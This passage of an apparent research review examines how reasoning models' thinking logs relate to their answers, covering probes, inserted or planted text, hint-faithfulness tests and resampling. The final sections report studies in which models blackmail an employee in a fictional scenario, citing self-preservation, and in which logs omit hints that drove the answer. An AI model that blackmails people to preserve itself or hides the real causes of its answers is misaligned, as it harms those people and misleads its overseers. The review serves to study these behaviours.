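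A commitment boundary may be visible to readers. In the snail log, it might well fall at the line about day 5, when the climb reaches 12 metres. The answer becomes fixed there because the model has just worked it out in the log. Scalena and colleagues report the boundary's position in the log, not its distance from the sentence that first states the answer, so their percentages don't show how far ahead of that sentence the model commits. Boppana and colleagues' comparison with a log reader addresses this, but only for multiple-choice questions.

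The choice of logs affects the percentages too. Scalena and colleagues dropped a log if the model could solve the problem without reasoning, or if the log raised the model's confidence by less than 50 points. This removes the cases in which the model commits earliest and makes the remaining logs more likely to contain a large jump in confidence. The researchers also warn that the forcing text pushes a model to commit to an answer it might have kept considering, and that the later sentences may have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure.

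### Confidence in wrong answers

A model can commit to an answer that is wrong. Ballon and colleagues forced an answer after each tenth of the log, on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Depending on the model, accuracy on GPQA rose from 31–42% with no log to 49–73% with the whole log. The models' confidence also rose, but at similar rates for right and wrong answers. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. A high probability late in a log therefore shows that the model has settled on an answer, but it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than an early one did.

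The models' confidence grew smoothly on average, but individual logs could still have the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues found. If each log jumps at a different point, the average over thousands of logs will rise gradually. Individual logs are therefore better than averages for studying how a model settles on an answer.

On 7 to 11% of GPQA questions, a model answered correctly without its log but incorrectly after writing it. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In other cases, the reasoning may have led the model to abandon a correct answer. That would resemble a verification failure, except that the correct answer might never appear in the log.

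The researchers also tested whether the log's content mattered or only its length and style. A log of equal length from a different question changed accuracy by between −18.4 and +3.0 points, while the model's own log raised it by 18.1 to 33.1 points. This counts against the idea that any text resembling reasoning helps. The model's own log with its tokens shuffled still raised accuracy by up to 10.8 points, so individual words account for some of the benefit.

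### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

A probe for correctness can predict accurately without detecting any judgement of a candidate answer. If it can distinguish hard questions from easy ones, it can predict that answers to the hard ones will be wrong.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, shows how much difference this can make. After only four tokens of a log, a probe on Qwen3-8B predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. David interprets this as an early self-assessment. But the problems came from two groups, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Given those rates, a "probe" that knew only which group each problem belonged to would reach an AUROC of about 0.77:

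$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{right}) + P(\text{hard} \mid \text{wrong})}{2} = \frac{0.726 + 0.820}{2} \approx 0.77$$

Within the two groups, the real probe scored 0.77 and 0.72, so it detected more than which group a problem belonged to. It could still have been detecting difficulty, which also varies within a group. David also stopped every log at 512 tokens, a limit that more than a third of the logs reached, and many of those presumably had no answer yet. If logs without an answer were counted as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which problems need long logs.

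The same objection applies to Zhang and colleagues' results, because their test sets mix problems of different difficulty, and the candidates in a log on a hard problem are more often wrong. Their success with early stopping doesn't answer the objection. Using the probe to decide when to stop gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping every log after a fixed number of candidates, which took a similar amount of computation. But a probe that detected only difficulty would also do better than a fixed number, because it would stop early on easy problems and let the model continue on hard ones.

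*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested these alternatives more thoroughly. It used Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Fortune reported the same kind of looped design for GPT-6 Astra. In Kirin's first test, the probe had access to everything up to the line where the model gives its final answer. An audit then found that 56% of the responses to a set of logic questions stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe might have been checking an answer in the text instead of predicting one.

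The later tests therefore use only the first 48 tokens of logs that had not yet stated an answer. These passages are all the same length, so length can't help the probe. On logic questions, the probe predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

Most of the probe's apparent advantage disappeared when Kirin generated 1,164 new questions and gave the comparison model six facts about each one, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. With these facts and the token probabilities, the comparison model reached 0.681, while the hidden states alone reached 0.683. The two together reached 0.734, an improvement of 0.053 over the comparison model, but the margin of error included zero.

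Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs, and the comparison model did so in 52%. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that hidden states predict correctness for reasons other than difficulty, but it comes from 43 questions of one type. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on school maths and 57% on another version of Ouro, and both margins of error included chance.

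The visible text contained the same information. A simple classifier based on the words in those 48 tokens got 75% of the 73 pairs right. Much of what both methods detected was timing. In 78% of all 237 pairs in the set, the model would state the wrong answer sooner, and the probe did well on these pairs and no better than chance on the rest. The model seems to have begun its hasty answers with different wording. Human readers might never notice this pattern, but finding it doesn't require access to hidden states.

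Kirin's study shows which controls the result from Zhang and colleagues still needs, but doesn't refute it, because their probe reads a candidate the model has already written. To test verification failures directly, researchers could take logs in which the model writes the right answer and then endorses a wrong one, and compare the probe's scores for the two. Both candidates answer the same question, so its difficulty couldn't explain a difference in scores. If the discarded right answer usually scored higher, then cases like Tabasco would be failures to use available information. If it scored no higher, the model's internal evaluation would be no better than its written one.

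The findings about commitment are much less vulnerable to this objection. A question's difficulty doesn't indicate whether the model will choose A or C, so it can't explain how Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted the final answer before the reasoning began. They also got a similar result without a probe, by forcing the model to answer. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that models often settle on an answer to an easy question before it appears in their logs. There is still little evidence that their hidden states also contain a judgement of whether that answer is right, beyond information about how difficult the question is.

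### Changing the hidden states

Kirin also tested whether altering the hidden states changes the answers, by adding a direction to them as Ouro reasoned. The study chose that direction in seven ways, including from the weights of a probe. The outputs changed, but none of the directions consistently changed the share of right answers. A probe can detect a pattern that accompanies right answers without causing them. However, the tests were small and the directions came from older probes, not the one that predicted correctness from the first 48 tokens, so the results are weak evidence that the model ignores the signal.

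Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied how the final answer uses the log by examining attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes a new one. In correct solutions to school maths problems, the final answer usually drew on the log in order, from beginning to end, and returned often to important steps. Human judges found this pattern in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. The researchers then shifted the model's hidden states towards those of correct solutions with the pattern and away from those of incorrect solutions without it, which raised accuracy by up to 2.6%.

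This is better evidence that answers depend on their logs than that models judge their candidate answers. A log with one clean line of working is easier to follow in order than one with five abandoned attempts, so the pattern may reflect how well the reasoning had already gone. The two groups of solutions also differed in correctness, so the small gain could have come from that or from the pattern.

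## Experiments that change the prompt or the log

A probe or a forced answer can show that a model favours day 5 while the reasoning in its log still supports day 6, but not whether that reasoning affects what the model does next. Researchers can test that only by changing the text and comparing the results. In the snail log, they could delete "Hmm, wait", paste in a finished solution that gives day 5, or add a false assurance that day 6 is right. If the model then behaves as before, the passage made no difference, even if it reads like a judgement.

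These tests predate today's reasoning models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut logs short after each sentence to see whether the answer was already fixed. It also noted that reasoning that comes before an answer doesn't necessarily cause it. Later researchers have added text to logs, swapped logs between models and planted hints in prompts.

### Giving a model the right answer

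In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (KONVENS 2025), Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif tried to induce verification failures. They had three open models, with 1.5, 7 and 70 billion parameters, solve problems from the 2024 AIME. They divided each log at every "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each part they pasted in the full reference solution, including the answer, usually introduced by "Alternatively," so that it looked like the model's next idea. The model then continued on its own.

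The researchers expected the models to adopt the solution, but the models often wrote much more, expressed doubt about it and sometimes dropped it. On one problem, the smallest model almost always ended with a wrong answer. On another, a model accepted the correct answer, 315, only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, writing that "given the time I have" the initial calculation might be right. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues read this as resignation or time pressure. But people write such things in exams, and the model may only have been imitating them.

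The paper mainly reports how many tokens the models wrote after the insertion, not how often they ended with the inserted answer. A model that checks a solution for 2,000 tokens and then accepts it has recognised the right answer, though slowly. Some of the rejections may also have occurred because a small model couldn't follow the maths in a competition solution.

The test also needs a counterpart with wrong solutions. A model that copied whatever solution it found would get a perfect score here without judging anything. A better measure is the difference

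$$P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{right solution inserted}) - P(\text{endorse} \mid \text{wrong solution inserted})$$

Liao and colleagues' runs with correct and altered solutions give a rough estimate of the difference. Even if every wrong answer after an altered solution was the planted one, the difference is 23 points for their DeepSeek model and 8 points for Qwen3-8B. Both models therefore distinguished between right and wrong solutions, but they often kept a wrong one.

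### Spotting a bad thought and recovering from it

A model might recognise a bad passage when someone asks about it and still be misled by it during its own reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared the two abilities. They mainly used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's logs. The bad passages were of four kinds:

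- rambling with no content;
- reasoning about an unrelated question;
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- a failed attempt at the actual question by a weaker model.

The researchers first showed each passage to the models and asked whether it had a particular fault, such as addressing a different question. Then they placed the same passages at the start of the models' own logs and let the models continue. The larger models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly when asked, but often followed it when it appeared in their logs. In the worst case, an inserted passage reduced a model's accuracy by 92% relative to its original level. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

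Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability to identify bad thoughts doesn't carry over to recovering from them. That fits the results for unrelated passages, though the direct question also helped the models by telling them what to look for. It fits the results for wrong candidate answers less well, because the models were bad at identifying failed attempts at the actual question even when asked, and did worse at this than at solving the questions from scratch. A model that keeps a wrong candidate in its log may therefore not recognize the error.

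How well models spot errors also depends on the task. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked models to find the first wrong step in ready-made solutions. The open model gpt-oss-120b found it in 91% of arithmetic problems but 51% of word-sorting problems. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's logs found it in 78% and 29%, respectively.

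Yang and colleagues also read 60 logs in which the 70-billion-parameter model had started from a short unrelated passage. The model reached the right answer in 30 of them. In 16 of these it noticed in the log that it was working on the wrong question, in 9 it returned to the right question only in its final response, and in 5 it was right by chance. In 28 of the 30 failures, it continued with the unrelated topic. Yet 29 of the failures contained at least one "aha moment", in which the model re-examined a detail of the wrong problem, so a coder who counted second thoughts would find self-monitoring in nearly all of them.

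Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a failed attempt or a complete solution to the altered question, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. For the other passages, the gain was 2 to 13 points. Written doubt can therefore affect the answer, at least when a researcher adds it after something has gone wrong. An instruction in the prompt to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by no more than 5 points either way, and usually less.

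### What happens to doubt when the log changes

Von Recum and colleagues object that a log beginning with someone else's text resembles an attack through the prompt more than a mistake in the model's own reasoning. They started from logs written by nine open models, using only problems that all nine could solve. They cut each log at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Most changes affected a single step. They inserted a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, a correct step by another model, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated log, or they scrambled the characters. The seventh change was to paraphrase the whole log up to the cut. The model then continued each altered log eight times.

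In most cases, the model still solved nearly all problems in at least five of the eight continuations. In a further test with up to five wrong steps in a row, the strongest models kept over 99% of their accuracy. These tasks are much easier than the one used by Yang and colleagues, whose result looks like the opposite. Here the model has to overcome one bad step among many good ones, on a problem it is known to solve, rather than a log that consists entirely of bad reasoning. A model can be good at correcting local errors and still be unable to abandon a complete wrong solution.

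The researchers also measured doubt in the 20 sentences after each change. They used a language model to label the sentences, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87). In unaltered logs, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, this is good evidence that written doubt depends on the text before it.

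But correct steps from another model also raised doubt, though less than false or irrelevant text did. After one such step, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and explained why. Some doubts may therefore be reactions to unfamiliar wording.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced the share of doubtful sentences to about 7% in the rewritten part, and the model continued in the same assured style, at about 8%. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other six changes, although von Recum and colleagues checked a sample and found that the meaning was unchanged. They infer that doubt is an important mechanism by which models recover, and that paraphrasing removes it.

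This is plausible, but the paraphrase changed more than the expressions of doubt. A language model without reasoning training wrote it, so the paraphrase probably also lost the informal tone, repetition and small steps typical of a reasoning log. In seven of the nine models the log then became shorter, as if the model had begun to write an ordinary solution. Removing only the expressions of doubt would be a cleaner test.

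The team's experiment with adding "Wait" is more direct. On logic problems, when the team inserted the opening of an unrelated log, adding "Wait" after it raised the share of problems the model still solved by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on where in the log the insertion came. After a wrong step or a false fact, the gain was about 1 point or less. Models recovered from most wrong steps without "Wait", so there was little room for improvement. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, "But wait" often followed a complete solution, where a model would normally stop unless something prompted it to reconsider. "Wait" seems to help most when the model would otherwise stop or carry on with the wrong task.

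### One model's log in another model

Researchers can insert a passage to test one part of a log, or give the whole log to a different model to test whether the text or the model reading it determines the answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, with seven open models and sentence pairs on which people disagree. The task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, so the researchers knew both the most popular label and how the others ranked.

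Each model received the logs of all seven, which gave 49 combinations. Without any log, the models' accuracy on one set, MNLI, ranged from 44% to 73%. With gpt-oss-20b's logs, every model scored 67.2%, and with those of a model called Olmo, every model scored 60.9%. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation between combinations came from the log and how much from the model reading it. They did this for accuracy and for how well each model's ranking of the three labels matched people's ranking:

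| Question set | Accuracy: due to log | Accuracy: due to model | Ranking: due to log | Ranking: due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% | 13.1% | 71.1% |
| SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 81.7% |

The log almost completely determines the top answer, while the order of the alternatives depends mainly on the model's prior preferences. According to the paper's abstract, the model accounts for over 80% of the ranking, which is true for SNLI but not for MNLI.

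The log affects the top answer mainly near its end. On MNLI, it accounted for 4% of the variation in accuracy halfway through and 65% nine tenths of the way through. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because logs usually end by stating a conclusion. If so, the 99% figure largely shows that models adopt the conclusion stated in the log, which they could do without following the argument that led to it.

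The result means that a log is a good guide to the answer a model will give but a poor guide to how it ranks the other candidates. Suppose a model settles on "neither" in its log after calling "contradiction" a close second. It may still assign "follows" a higher probability than "contradiction", because "follows" is its usual second choice. A reader who ranks rejected candidates by how much praise or space they receive in the log is probably describing the text rather than the model's final preferences.

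This conclusion has two limits. First, the logs may have contained little about the order of the alternatives, leaving the models no ranking to follow. Logs with an explicit ranking would test this. Second, the researchers measured the ranking by the probabilities the models gave each label. Earlier in the log, a candidate's written standing could still affect which candidate the model examines next, even if it doesn't affect the final probabilities.

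### When the answer departs from the log's conclusion

Complete logs usually contain working and a conclusion that agree, so they can't show which of the two the model relies on. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, separated them by changing only the conclusion. They gave six open models logs on hard science questions (GPQA) and simple factual questions (from MMLU). At the end of each log they added either a bare claim that a different option was correct or a plausible argument for it, written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often three of the models gave the planted answer:

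| Model | Bare claim, science | Argued claim, science | Bare claim, facts | Argued claim, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 23% | 20% | 86% | 68% |
| R1-32B | 17% | 43% | 74% | 90% |
| QwQ-32B | 17% | 21% | 10% | 12% |

The two R1 models learned from DeepSeek-R1's logs, while QwQ's developers trained it by reinforcement learning. On the science questions, all three usually gave a different answer from the one in the last line of the log.

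Xiong and colleagues count this as unfaithfulness, because someone monitoring the log would expect the planted answer. They grant that it isn't always a failure. When pages of working support C and a final sentence gives B without a reason, choosing C is sound judgement. On the science questions, R1-32B followed claims with supporting arguments much more often than claims without them, which is consistent with weighing reasons. QwQ ignored both kinds, which might mean that it relied on the working or that it favoured certain answers regardless of what was in the log.

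Some of the judging also takes place after the log. Many models write a short explanation before the final answer, and when researchers made R1-7B answer immediately instead, it followed the bare claim on science questions in 77% of cases, up from 23%. In one case, QwQ's log ended with "The final answer should be B", and QwQ answered B when it had to answer immediately but A when it could explain first. A reader who stops at the end of the log may therefore miss the step in which the model rejects a candidate. This is a good reason to define endorsement by the final answer rather than the last verdict in the log.

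In another experiment, Xiong and colleagues inserted a false restatement of the options, such as one that moved each option to the next letter. They checked whether the model corrected the mistake and kept its conclusion, or followed the mistake and changed its conclusion to match. QwQ did one or the other in 40% of science cases when the false step read like ordinary reasoning, but in 69% when it read like a second look ("wait, let me recheck the options"). The difference was smaller or reversed for some other insertions. Here, at least, phrasing a step as a reconsideration seems to have made the model take more account of it.

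### Causes the log leaves out

Someone might add to the snail puzzle, "My teacher thinks it's day 6." If the model then answers day 6 and its log never mentions the teacher, the log may omit the real cause of the answer. To test for this, researchers compare a model's answers with and without the hint, select the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one, and count how many of those logs mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), reports a well-known experiment of this type, in which the logs didn't always mention the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than ordinary models do.

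*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. When a hint influenced the answer, the log acknowledged it in 40% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and averaged over five types of hint. The rate varied as much with the type of hint as with the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96% of hints involving a grader but 24% of those that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Hints that pressured a model to be consistent had the lowest average rate across models, at 34%. A single faithfulness score for a model therefore hides large differences between types of hint. The score also depends on the judge, which in this paper was another language model.

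An omitted cause is different from a misstated verdict. Three versions of the snail log show the difference:

- The model works out day 6, answers day 6 and doesn't mention the teacher. Its verdict on day 6 agrees with its answer, but the log omits a cause.
- The model writes that day 5 is wrong and then answers day 5. Here the written verdict doesn't match what the model does.
- The model rejects day 5 "because the snail slips back every night", but it would have accepted the same reasoning for a candidate it preferred. The verdict matches the answer, but the stated reason isn't the one that decided it.

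Hint experiments detect the first of these. They show that a log isn't a complete list of causes, and Ericsson and Simon never claimed that human speech was one either. The experiments don't show that the verdicts in the log are false. The other two matter more to someone coding how a model judges its candidates.

Paired questions come closer to testing stated reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", in which exactly one answer should be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked the reverse, it again answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these it argued that "south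 of" means little for places on different continents, although it had relied on that kind of comparison to answer the first question.

The researchers flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the error matched a general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only biases that are strong, consistent and tied to yes or no. It would miss a model that switches standards between candidates on a single question, as Grok might when it calls one pun forced and accepts an equally weak one.

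Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation. A different word order might lead a model to recall different facts, which then produce a different answer. In that case the log would be an accurate record of the reasoning, and the fault would lie in the model's recall. Their probes found part of the bias in the hidden states before the reasoning began. This supports the view that the model leans towards an answer first and then finds reasons for it, but it doesn't rule out the recall explanation in individual cases.

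### Would the model have written this itself?

Most of these experiments insert text into the log that the model might never have produced itself. If a doubt written by a researcher has no effect, the model may ignore doubts, or that particular sentence may not fit. An unlikely sentence can put the model into a state that it would rarely reach by itself, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. The source of the sentence doesn't matter in itself, because an ordinary language model computes the same hidden states whether it generated the sentence or a researcher pasted it in.

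In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) have the model itself write the changes to its log. To test the effect of a doubt at some point in a log, they cut the log there and have the model write the next sentence many times. They keep the sentences that express doubt and let the model continue from each. Every inserted sentence is therefore one the model could plausibly have written there.

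They compared this method with pasting in sentences, using a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted doubts, ethical considerations, pauses and other sentences that might discourage the act. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or the same model's other logs barely changed how often the models blackmailed or blew the whistle. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

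This suggests that earlier experiments with pasted text may have underestimated how much written doubts matter. But the resampled sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific than stock sentences and could name the plan they concerned. The immediate effects differed less than the final ones. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 67% of resampled sentences and 65% of handwritten ones.

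Resampling also improves on deleting a sentence. After a deletion, the model may write the same thought again a few lines later, which makes the thought look unimportant. Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until the thought no longer returns, and they call the number of attempts its resilience. They then compare the final outcomes with and without it:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ absent}) \,\|\, p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ present})\,\bigr]$$

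$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If 95% of the snail log's continuations ended in day 5 with "Hmm, wait" and 70% did without it, that sentence's importance would be about 0.32.

For sentences about self-preservation, such as one stating that the model's survival takes precedence, the value was only 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes are about equally likely, that is a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail, even though the models give it as a reason. Their result shows that *writing* the reason has little effect, but the threat to the model is still in the prompt and could influence the model without appearing in the log.

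Sentences that plan the blackmail had higher values, partly because of the method, which counts only continuations in which the content never returns. A log that never plans blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the effect of the original sentence. Applying the method to doubts would raise the same problem. Logs in which no doubt returns may be those in which the model found nothing wrong, and their answers would probably tend to be correct for that reason.

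The team also used resampling to study hints that a log doesn't mention. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam-style questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the hint clearly shifted the answers. For each of these, they chose one log that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue 100 times from the first sentence of the log, 100 times from the first two sentences, and so on.

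The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the log, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had evidently influenced many small steps, each plausible enough that a model without the hint didn't immediately reject it. A log that reached the same answer for any other reason would probably produce a similar increase, so the increase alone doesn't identify the hint's contribution. But it shows that a log can omit a cause and still contain reasoning that affects the answer.

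The hint also made the model reconsider less often. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in logs with a hint. Someone comparing the two sets of logs could conclude that the model was more confident in its own reasoning on the hinted questions, when the difference came from a hint in the prompt that the log might never mention.
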